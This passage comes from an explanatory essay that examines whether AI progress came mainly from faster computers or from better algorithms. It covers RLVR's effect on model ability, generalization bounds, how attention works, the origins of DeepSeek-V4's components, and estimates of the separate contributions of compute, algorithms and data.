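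They also found that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although more problems went from solved to unsolved. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so some problems would switch groups by chance. Their other experiment, which trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, is more convincing because it raised pass@256 on difficult tests above that of the original model. This is possible if training also makes wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers the model has hardly tried.

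Cai and colleagues got models past the plateau with a teacher's help. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, showed it the teacher's worked solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This shows that a model's limits can move, but it supports Yue and colleagues as much as it contradicts them, because the new ideas came from the teacher.

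ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, made a stronger claim for reinforcement learning alone. It trained a model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks, and the trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original failed no matter how many attempts it made.

Researchers still disagree in 2026 about whether this kind of training adds new ability, and they sometimes interpret similar results differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about the training, reports that a model with 14 billion parameters gained 2.1 points at one attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% at 64 attempts. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that scores rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. Yue and colleagues had looked for a rise at 256 attempts as a sign of new ability, but Bangera and Gupta concluded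 that the knowledge was already there, partly because probes for reasoning mistakes worked about equally well throughout training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, identifying 13 internal features that are absent early in reinforcement learning and active by the end.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They first trained a network on images of digits, some much rarer than others, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Practice on the rare digits at first increased the share of images the network could get right within several attempts, but with longer training the network forgot the common digits. In fields such as mathematics, where language models already know a lot, such forgetting could hide real gains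 on hard problems. Models have little to forget on unfamiliar tasks, such as the puzzles in ProRL.

The claim that reinforcement learning can't add anything now looks too strong, but there is good evidence that the standard method mainly makes models more reliable at what they could already sometimes do, at least in mathematics and programming. Most of this evidence comes from open models with no more than 32 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for the much larger training runs of leading companies. Reliability also matters more than the debate suggests. A model that goes from solving a problem once in a thousand attempts to solving it every other time gains almost nothing at very large *k*, but it becomes useful to someone who asks only once.

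### Why does a good climb also generalize?

It is puzzling that oversized networks generalize, because they have plenty of room to memorize their training examples instead.

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. When they trained ordinary image networks on the photographs with random labels, the networks learned the labels perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images. With the correct labels, the same networks classified most new images correctly. The older explanation of generalization, that a model is too inflexible to fit noise, can't work for these networks because they can fit noise.

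In 2025 Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that this isn't as mysterious as it seems, because another part of the older theory covers the case. It considers how simple the solution is, not how many solutions the network could represent. For a single model chosen in advance, the chance that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on *n* random examples by more than *t* is at most e^(−2*nt*²). Training chooses among many models, so we have to allow for the chance that one of them looks good by luck. We can do this by giving each model a share of the permitted risk, with half as much for every additional bit needed to describe it. With a total risk of 1%, a model that takes *b* bits to describe has a gap of at most

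√((0.69*b* + 4.6) / 2*n*)

The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula. If a network trained on 50,000 correctly labeled images could be compressed to 5,000 bits, its error rate on new images would be at most 19 percentage points higher than on the training images. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels can't be compressed nearly as far, because anyone with the images could use it to recover the labels, which contain about 166,000 bits of information. The formula then gives a limit of 107 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The same theory is therefore consistent with networks generalizing well from real labels but not from random ones.

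Wilson also reproduced the effect with a polynomial of very high degree, using a penalty that discouraged higher-order terms without ruling them out. The polynomial fit a smooth curve to orderly data but could still pass through random points.

The formula doesn't explain why training finds a solution with a short description when longer ones would fit the examples equally well. One possible reason is that wide valleys are easier to find, and parameters in a wide valley can be described with fewer digits because they don't have to be precise. Hill climbing may not be essential for this. In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tried random parameters until some fit all the training examples, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent. This was feasible only with tiny sets of examples, because guessing would take far too long with larger ones.

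## How old are the algorithms?

Hill climbing is an old idea, but nobody could train a trillion-parameter model by hill climbing alone. Developers combine it with many other techniques, which date from different decades. DeepSeek's largest model of 2026 is a convenient example because *DeepSeek-V4* describes its design and training in detail and cites the papers that introduced most of the newer parts.

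The learning methods are the oldest parts. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published the idea behind stochastic gradient descent, making corrections from noisy estimates instead of exact ones, in 1951. Seppo Linnainmaa described backpropagation in 1970 as a general way to compute slopes, without applying it to neural networks. Ronald Williams published the policy gradient in 1992. Most of the architecture is from 2014 or later:

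| Part | What it does | First version | Version in DeepSeek-V4 | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | Corrects the parameters after each batch of examples | 1951 | Batches of up to 94.4 million tokens | Every correction needs all 33 trillion tokens |
| Backpropagation | Computes all the slopes in one backward pass | 1970 | Essentially the same | Every correction needs an extra run for each parameter |
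| Mixture of experts | Sends each token through a few of many small networks | 1991 | 2024 | Every token passes through 1.6 trillion parameters instead of 49 billion |
| Policy gradient | Makes attempts with high scores more likely | 1992 | GRPO, 2024 | A pass-or-fail score gives no slope to follow |
| Attention | Lets each token draw on earlier ones | 2014 | Compressed attention, 2026 | All earlier text has to fit into a summary of fixed size |
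| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output | 2015 | Constrained hyper-connections, 2025 | Very deep networks train badly |
| Normalization | Rescales the numbers inside the network | 2015 | RMSNorm, 2019 | Attention scores can grow out of control |
| Position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | 2015 | Rotary encoding, 2021 | An attention layer can't tell which of two earlier words came first |
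| Optimizer | Turns slopes into parameter changes | Momentum, 1964 | Muon, 2024 | Training is slower and less stable |

Researchers dispute some of the dates in the third column. Some parts are also more necessary than others. Training at this size would be infeasible without backpropagation, whereas without Muon it would only take longer and break down more often.

The basic training loop has hardly changed. At the maximum batch size, 33 trillion tokens are enough for about 350,000 corrections, only about twice as many as Karpathy made for his tiny digit reader. Each correction now uses far more data and changes far more parameters.

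Most of those parameters are in the experts. Each layer of DeepSeek's model has 384 experts, and a small router picks six of them for each token. One additional expert processes every token.

### How attention works

The transformer is the strongest candidate for a new algorithm since the 1980s, mainly because of the way it uses attention. Before 2017, the leading language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and after each one updates its state, a fixed-size list of numbers. It therefore has only as much space to store a long text as a short one.

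Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that encoding a whole sentence as one fixed-length vector was a bottleneck in translation. They let their network use all the words of the original sentence and learn which ones mattered for the next translated word, but they still used recurrent networks to read and write the sentences. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and called the result the transformer.

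In today's language models, an attention layer does the following for each token:

1. It multiplies the token's list of numbers by three sets of parameters, which gives three new lists called the query, the key and the value.
2. It compares the token's query with its own key and with the key of every earlier token. The score is the dot product, meaning that it multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results. It then divides each score by the square root of the length of the lists.
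3. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
4. It adds up the values of all these tokens, each multiplied by its weight.

For example, suppose the query for "it" in "Anna dropped the glass and it broke" is (2, 0, 1, 1). Considering only three of the earlier words, suppose the keys are (2, 1, 1, 1) for "glass", (0, 2, 1, 1) for "Anna" and (1, 3, −1, −1) for "dropped". The dot products are 6, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 3, 1 and 0, which become weights of 84%, 11% and 4%. The output for "it" is therefore mostly the value of "glass", and later layers can use this to predict "broke".

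After training, an ordinary layer uses the same weights for every input, while an attention layer computes new weights for every text in a way that training has determined. DeLong's description of language models as kernel smoothers fits a single attention layer quite well, since the layer's output is an average of known values. But the layer averages over the tokens of the current text, not over the training examples.

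The division in the second step can prevent a plateau. If queries and keys each have 64 random numbers with a variance of 1, a typical dot product is about 8. Two tokens with scores of 8 and 0 would get weights of 99.97% and 0.03%, and small changes to the parameters would hardly affect them. Dividing the scores by 8 turns the weights into 73% and 27%, which respond much more to such changes. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this plateau was why undivided dot products worked badly when queries and keys were long lists of numbers.

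### From attention to a transformer

A single attention layer averages everything into one result, so it can't easily pick out both the subject of a sentence and the previous adjective at once. The original transformer therefore runs eight smaller versions, called heads, in parallel. Each works with lists of 64 numbers instead of 512, so the eight together take about as much computation as one full-sized version.

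After attention, a feed-forward network processes each token separately. It has one hidden layer, like the networks in Cybenko's theorem, but its 2,048 units are ReLUs. DeepSeek's model uses the mixture of experts instead. Residual connections add the input of each part, attention and feed-forward, to its output, and normalization keeps the numbers in a manageable range. This whole arrangement occurs six times in the original transformer and 61 times in DeepSeek's largest model.

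Attention by itself ignores order. In a single layer, the output for "yesterday" would be the same in "dog bites man yesterday" and "man bites dog yesterday". Vaswani and colleagues therefore added to each token a pattern of sines and cosines that depends on its position. They also tried learned patterns, which gave nearly identical results. DeepSeek's model uses a later method that rotates part of every query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If two tokens move ten places along, both rotate by the same extra angle and their dot product doesn't change, so the encoding reflects only how far apart they are.

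The transformer's main advantage over recurrent networks is that it can process all the tokens of a training text at once, because the text is already known. A recurrent network needs the state after token 999 before it can process token 1,000, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps. To prevent the transformer from looking ahead, engineers set the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Information also travels directly between any two tokens, which makes long-distance connections easier to learn.

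Attention has to compare each token with all the earlier ones. For *n* tokens, each represented by a list of *d* numbers, an attention layer's work grows in proportion to *n*²*d*, compared with *nd*² for a recurrent layer. For a sentence of 50 tokens and lists of 512 numbers, attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer. With a million tokens and the lists of 7,168 numbers in DeepSeek's model, it would need about 140 times as much.

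Vaswani and colleagues took much of the transformer's design from earlier work, including residual connections and normalization. Others had already used attention within a single text, though almost always together with a recurrent network. The new elements were scaled attention scores, multiple attention heads and the removal of recurrence. The larger of their two models set a record in English-to-German translation after only three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors.

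### What is new in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek lists three main innovations in its 2026 model, namely hybrid attention, constrained hyper-connections and Muon.

The hybrid attention reduces the computation needed for long texts by alternating between two kinds of layer. One kind merges the information from every four tokens into one entry, which leaves 250,000 entries for a million-token text. A preliminary comparison that takes little computation then selects the 1,024 most relevant entries. The other kind merges every 128 tokens, which leaves about 7,800 entries, and uses all of them. Both kinds also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent tokens usually matter most.

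Hyper-connections extend residual connections by passing four lists of numbers from layer to layer instead of one, and mixing them at every layer. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable with many such layers, because small increases compound. If each mixing step enlarged the numbers by 10%, they would be more than 300 times as large after 61 layers. DeepSeek therefore restricted the mixing to tables of non-negative numbers in which every row and column adds up to 1, so mixing can't make the signal grow. To obtain such a table, the program rescales the columns and then the rows, and repeats this 20 times. Richard Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp published this procedure in 1967.

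Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, combines the current slopes with those of earlier steps and then evens out the result. The slopes for a layer form a table of numbers, and we can split any such table into separate directions, each with its own strength. Usually a few directions are much stronger than the rest, so plain gradient descent mostly moves along those. Muon brings all the strengths close to 1 by repeatedly applying a formula to the whole table. In the last two rounds, the formula turns each strength *s* into

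2*s* − 1.5*s*³ + 0.5*s*⁵

A strength of 0.8 becomes 0.996 in one round, and a strength of 1 stays the same. The model still learns from the slopes that backpropagation computes, but no longer moves in the direction of steepest descent in the ordinary sense. DeepSeek uses Muon for most of the model and AdamW, an optimizer from 2017, for the rest.

During the training runs, the loss sometimes shot up, and going back to an earlier version of the model helped only for a while. DeepSeek's engineers traced these spikes to extreme values in the experts, which the router seemed to make worse. They stopped the spikes by temporarily using a slightly older version of the parameters to choose experts, and by capping some of the values in the network. They don't fully understand why this works. The need for these fixes shows that a faster computer isn't always enough to run an old algorithm on a larger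 scale.

### Who had the ideas first?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on neural networks since the late 1980s, argues that the important principles of modern AI are older than most people think. His *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) dates deep learning by stochastic gradient descent to 1967–68, backpropagation to 1970 and linear transformers to 1991. He agrees with Kosko about the importance of hardware as well as the dates, and one section of the history is titled "It's the Hardware, Stupid!"

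Schmidhuber's case is strong for backpropagation. Linnainmaa's method computes slopes the same way today's software does. Paul Werbos later proposed using it for neural networks, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained with it can learn useful internal features. The dispute is mainly about how to divide credit between the person who invented a method and the people who showed what it was good for.

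The claim about transformers is more complicated. Suppose an attention layer uses the dot products directly as weights, without the exponential and without dividing by the total. If the tokens so far have keys *k*ᵢ and values *v*ᵢ, the output for a query *q* is

Σ (*q* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ = *Wq*, where *W* = Σ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ

Here *W* is a table of numbers. The layer can add each token's contribution to *W*, discard the token, and still produce the same output as if it had stored every key and value. *W* works like the parameters of a second network, and the first network updates them with each token. Schmidhuber proposed such a system in 1991. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that it is formally equivalent to this simplified kind of attention.

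But the simplification removes an important property of the transformer, which stores every key and value separately. *W* has a fixed size, so it can store only a limited number of keys without mixing them up. For instance, suppose the key (1, 0) has the value 5 and the key (0, 1) has the value 7. A query of (1, 0) returns 5. If we add a third key, (0.6, 0.8), with the value 10, the same query returns 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 11. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber note in *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions* that linear transformers are equivalent to systems that resemble recurrent networks and have a state of fixed size. Bahdanau and colleagues wanted to remove this same limit. The standard transformer avoids it, but its memory grows with the text. The 1991 system therefore anticipated keys and values, but not the transformer as a whole.

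Residual connections have a similar history. *InfinityEBSD* (2025), a paper on generating maps of crystal structure, explains that adding layers to a very deep network often made even its training error worse. One reason is that slopes can shrink as they pass back through the layers. If every layer halved them, they would be about 2 × 10¹⁸ times smaller after 61 layers. A residual connection gives them a path on which they don't shrink. Kaiming He and colleagues made these connections famous in December 2015 with a network that won a major image recognition contest.

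*Five Months in Munich*, by the Substack writer akmaier, traces the idea to a 1991 thesis by Sepp Hochreiter, then Schmidhuber's student. It continued in the LSTM of 1997 and in the Highway Networks that Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber published in May 2015. A Highway Network also adds a layer's input to its output, but learned gates control how much of each gets through. Schmidhuber calls He's network a Highway Network with its gates always open. This seems a fair description of the mathematics, though without the gates the design was simpler and needed fewer parameters.

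akmaier also connects Schmidhuber's work of 1991 with pretraining and with the distillation that DeepSeek used for an earlier model, but doesn't want to erase "the Decades That Made It Scale". That seems right to me as a reading of the whole dispute: 

Schmidhuber's dates are mostly right for the principles, but turning those principles into systems that could learn from trillions of tokens took years of further work.

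### An old method on a faster computer

Two experiments help separate the contribution of hardware from that of better methods. In the first, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, kept the old method but changed the computer. At the time, most experts thought plain backpropagation didn't work well for deep networks, partly because of the shrinking slopes, so they used more complicated methods, such as training the network one layer at a time. Cireşan and colleagues wondered whether plain backpropagation just needed more training time.

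"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) describes five ordinary networks with two to nine hidden layers and up to 12 million parameters. They were trained with backpropagation on graphics processors, which ran it 40 times as fast as a normal processor. The best network got 35 of 10,000 test digits wrong, or 0.35%, compared with 0.39% for the best previous method. Training took almost five days and would have taken about half a year without the graphics processor.

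A difference of four digits is too small to show that the old method was better, but it shows that the complicated methods weren't necessary for this task. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", although they expected a combination of both to prevail in the future.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence for Kosko's title, but the result didn't depend on hardware alone. Before every pass through the training data, the researchers slightly rotated, stretched and distorted all 60,000 images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. They credited this with preventing such large networks from memorizing the examples. They took the elastic distortions from a 2003 paper by Patrice Simard and colleagues. Since Cireşan and colleagues reported no results without distorted images, we can't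 tell how much of the success was due to the faster processor alone. A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reduced the error rate to 0.31% by combining several networks (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, 2011).

### New methods on an old task

Karpathy's reconstruction of the 1989 digit reader provides the opposite comparison. Cutting the training time from three days to 90 seconds couldn't by itself make the network more accurate, because the network still did the same calculations. He then added newer methods one after another and counted the mistakes on the 2,007 test digits:

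| Change, in addition to those above | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| None (replica of the 1989 network) | 82 |
| Modern loss function | 87 |
| AdamW optimizer | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLUs | 32 |
| 50,000 training images instead of 7,291 | 24 |

Dropout randomly switches off some units during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. With the original training images, the new methods together removed 61% of the mistakes. They would have increased the training time in 1989 from three days to almost twelve, so LeCun and colleagues could have used them if they had known about them. More data alone reduced the mistakes from 82 to 54.

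These figures are approximate. The original training images seem to be lost, so Karpathy used similar ones from a later collection. His replica made 82 mistakes, while the 1989 paper reported 102. He also judged each change by the same test digits, which makes the final result look slightly better than it would on new digits.

Faster computers also made it easier to find the improvements. Karpathy could try an idea in minutes, while each attempt in 1989 would have taken days. So a method that would have worked on the old computer may have been discovered only because newer ones were faster.

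Some newer methods make little difference at such a small scale. Karpathy tried a tiny transformer with about as many parameters as the 1989 network, and it did worse than the old design. He also noted that residual connections and normalization matter only in much larger networks, where they mostly keep training stable. Researchers using old hardware would therefore have missed the value of some of the most important inventions since 1989.

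### What counts as an algorithm?

If "algorithm" means the rule a machine learns by, Kosko is largely right. The learning methods in DeepSeek's model are decades old, and even Muon only changes how slopes are turned into corrections.

Computer scientists usually draw finer distinctions between algorithms, though. Strassen's method for multiplying matrices counts as a different algorithm from the school method because it takes different steps, even though both give the same answers. By this standard, attention is a different algorithm from a recurrent network. It processes a text in a different order, the time and memory it needs grow differently with the length of the text, and it stores information that a recurrent network's fixed-size state would lose.

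Kosko could reply that attention isn't *fundamentally* new, but he doesn't say what would qualify. If every method that uses slopes and simple arithmetic counts as old, then so will almost any future neural network, whatever it can do, and his claim tells us little. By the ordinary standard, his claim was already doubtful in 2015, a year after Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention, and the transformer made it clearly wrong in 2017.

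## How much of the progress came from faster computers?

Kosko's third claim, that the advance came from faster computers, could be true even if the transformer is a new algorithm, because the transformer may have contributed little compared with the machines it runs on. Several groups of researchers have tried to estimate how much compute, algorithms and data each contributed. Their estimates differ enormously, partly because good records are scarce and partly because the same algorithm can help far more on a large computer than on a small one.

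### Faster chips or more chips?

Kosko credits Moore's law, the doubling of circuit density about every two years. Over ten years, that makes five doublings, or a factor of 2⁵ = 32. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the training compute of notable AI models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Over ten years, that is a factor of 4.1¹⁰, or about 1.3 million.

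A factor of 1.3 million is a little over 20 doublings, and Moore's law accounts for five of them. The other 15, a factor of about 42,000, came mostly from buying more chips, running them for longer, and switching to chips that suit neural networks. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues got a 40-fold speed-up from graphics processors alone, more than Moore's law provides in a decade.

The total stock of chips shows the same pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, compared with the 1.4-fold a year that doubling every two years would give.

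Kosko could accept that most of the extra compute came from more chips and still maintain that the algorithms contributed little.

### Measuring an algorithm in units of compute

To compare algorithms with hardware in a common unit, researchers usually use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 4. A developer can use a quarter of the compute to reach the same loss, or use the full 10²⁰ FLOP on the new method. If the gain is still 4 at that size, the result matches what the old method would achieve with 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

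Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019, the best methods could match AlexNet, the leading image network of 2012, with only one forty-fourth of the compute (cited in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models*). Moore's law gives a hardware improvement of about 11 times over the same seven years.

Another group made the comparison that Kosko's title suggests, using programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true. They ran modern programs on computers from around 1999 and old programs on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better algorithms helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

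Nobody can train a modern language model on a computer from 1999 in a reasonable time, so researchers have to estimate how much of the progress in language models came from faster computers. Such estimates can vary greatly with the target level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the estimated compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halves about every three weeks.

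### What the record of old models suggests

Ho and colleagues collected published results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. About 231 had enough information to use. The researchers assumed that a model's loss falls in a regular way as its parameters and training data increase, and that each year of research has the same effect as multiplying both by fixed amounts. From the amounts that best fit the results, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

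Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total gain from algorithms over the period at 22,000-fold, or about 14 doublings. Compute grew by seven orders of magnitude, or about 23 doublings, so Ho and colleagues concluded that additional compute contributed more than better algorithms. But Moore's law would account for only five or six of those 23 doublings, far fewer than the 14 from algorithms.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the method treats all developers in the same year as if they had equally good algorithms, which can bias its estimates. If developers with worse algorithms make up for them with more data, extra data will look less useful than it is, and the method will give too much of the credit to the passage of time. If the best developers have both better algorithms and more data, the method will give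 too little credit to the passage of time.

Whitfill found a hint that the first error is the real one. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, doubling the data lowers the part of the loss that depends on data by less than 3%. In experiments that kept the algorithm fixed, doubling the data lowered that part by about 23%. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is the yearly improvement divided by the effect of data, so if the effect is nine times too small, the rate is about nine times too high. Because the rate compounds, this correction would reduce 22,000 to about three.

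Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two figures may differ for other reasons. For example, the experiments allow for a floor on the loss, while Ho and colleagues' preferred model does not. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year produced estimates of 93% or 16.5%, depending on the direction of the bias.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an article for the research institute Epoch AI, Anson Ho called the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He also collected other estimates, whose error ranges together run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One of them, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is 6-fold using that paper's main method. Direct comparisons between pairs of models gave results from 2-fold to 400-fold.

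Comparing the training compute of two similarly capable models can give a badly wrong estimate of the rate of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If we treated this as a trend, training efficiency would improve 5-fold a month, or about 244 million-fold a year.

Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, and he thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. But he finds his guess hard to reconcile with what researchers changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs look quite similar.

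### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues went looking for the missing gains with experiments. They started from a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each part of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
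| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sines and cosines | 1.44 |
| Newer non-linear function in the units | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for shrinking the step size | Less than 1.05 |

The combined gain is smaller than the product of the individual gains. Multiplying the separate measurements predicts that a transformer with four 2017-style parts would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The parts of a design suit one another, so an old part does more harm in a modern network than alongside other old parts. All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the individual gains predicts a 21.7-fold gain.

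The researchers took rough figures from the literature for some improvements they didn't test: mixture of experts (a factor of about 2), better training data (about 3) and better ways to split text into tokens (about 1.6). Even if these multiply fully with the gains they did test, the total is only 76, far below 22,000.

### Why the same algorithm is worth more on a larger computer

Gundlach and colleagues' proposed explanation is that they had measured the gains on models that were too small. They trained LSTMs of many sizes, up to about 20 million parameters, and transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning its compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of compute.

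The fitted curves show how fast the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. They level off at an assumed loss floor of 1.9, which reflects how unpredictable the text itself is. With ten times as much compute, the LSTM's loss above this floor falls by 14%, and that of a 2017-style transformer by 19%. An LSTM needs about 21 times as much compute to match what the transformer gains from ten times as much. The transformer's advantage therefore roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and it grows more than 90-fold over the six such increases from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP.

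Another scale-dependent improvement was a better division of compute between model size and data. Under the formula in the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, with 100 times as much compute, the model should be about 29 times as large but trained on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, so about tenfold each. The two formulas give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but the difference grows in much larger models. This improvement came from choosing the model's size better, without a new learning rule or a faster computer.

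For the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the total gain over the LSTM as follows:

- The move from the LSTM to a transformer of the kind Kaplan's team recommended gives a factor of 352.
- Rebalancing model size and data gives 3.7.
- Everything else gives 2.6.

The product is about 3,360, or 11.7 doublings. The two scale-dependent changes account for 10.3 of these doublings, or 88%. The estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger than this product. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations might explain the difference.

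The experiments are solid evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute within the range tested, but the reconstruction's total of 3,360 is an educated guess. It depends on extending the LSTM's curve to compute budgets about 100,000 times as large as that of the biggest LSTM in the experiments. If the difference between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would fall to 485 or rise to 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at a measured point. An LSTM might also scale better if it had the years of careful tuning that transformers have had. And it's unclear how many developers ever followed the 2020 recipe.

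### Can we divide the credit at all?

If algorithms work better on larger computers, the answer depends on the order in which we count the improvements. The next table shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match each combination of budget and algorithm, using the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues of a 20-fold total gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP and a 3,360-fold gain in 2023:

| Training compute | LSTM | Algorithms of 2023 |
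|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 1.3 × 10²² | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |

From the top left to the bottom right, the improvement is about 32 doublings. If we change the algorithm first and then enlarge the computer, we credit the algorithm with a factor of 20, or 13% of the doublings. If we enlarge the computer first, we credit the algorithm with a factor of 3,360, or 37%. Both calculations are correct, but they differ by a factor of 168 that appears only when the new algorithm runs on the large computer, so we can't credit it to either one alone.

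Kosko is right that compute contributed more than algorithms in either order. But algorithms contributed 4 to 12 of the 32 doublings, while ten years of Moore's law contributed five. If "faster computers" means denser circuits, as it does in his essay, better algorithms contributed about as much as faster computers or considerably more.

Scale dependence also makes it hard to measure how fast algorithms are improving. If a company trained a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year but never changed the design, its models would become about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. But they would stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress by that comparison would be zero. A statistical estimate that uses old models as its baseline can therefore show rapid algorithmic progress even when no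 one has invented a better algorithm.

Kosko's account fits small laboratories better than large ones. For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms contributed a factor of about 20, less than the factor of 32 from Moore's law.

### What separates the best models since 2022

The change from LSTMs to transformers was over before ChatGPT appeared, so it can't explain the improvement in language models since then. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They tried to predict each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from its training compute, release period and developer. They attributed the remaining variation to the individual model.

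Compute accounts for most of the performance of frontier models. Its share was 77% for the best model at the beginning of the period, one of Meta's Llama models, and 88% for the best model at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues summarize this as 80 to 90%. Between the two models, training compute rose almost 5,000-fold, or about 12 doublings, while algorithmic progress that all developers shared contributed a factor of 7.5, or about three doublings.

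Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the differences in performance. Some developers get far more performance than others from the same compute, and efficiency also varies widely among models from the same developer. At one company, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute about 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on the test fell 50-fold. Better methods mostly improved small models, while the best models improved because they used more compute.

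The figure for the frontier is uncertain for two reasons. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.5 or the amount of text it trained on, so its compute is an estimate. The calculation also assumes that an algorithmic improvement helps by the same factor at every scale. If an improvement helps mainly large models, the calculation will count some of its benefit as a benefit of compute.

### Better data

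Kosko's title doesn't cover better data. In September 2026, an experiment compared the contributions of better data and better models to pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took a publicly known way of building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained small models on different combinations of method and text, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

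Replacing the 2019 model recipe with the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 3.7, while replacing the training text gave a gain of 12.0. The 2019 text was about nine billion tokens, taken only from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 text comes from a much larger part of the web, and a trained classifier picks out the text that helps a model most.

The gains from newer recipes and newer text overlap, much as the gains from the parts of the transformer did. The newest recipe and the newest text together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold.

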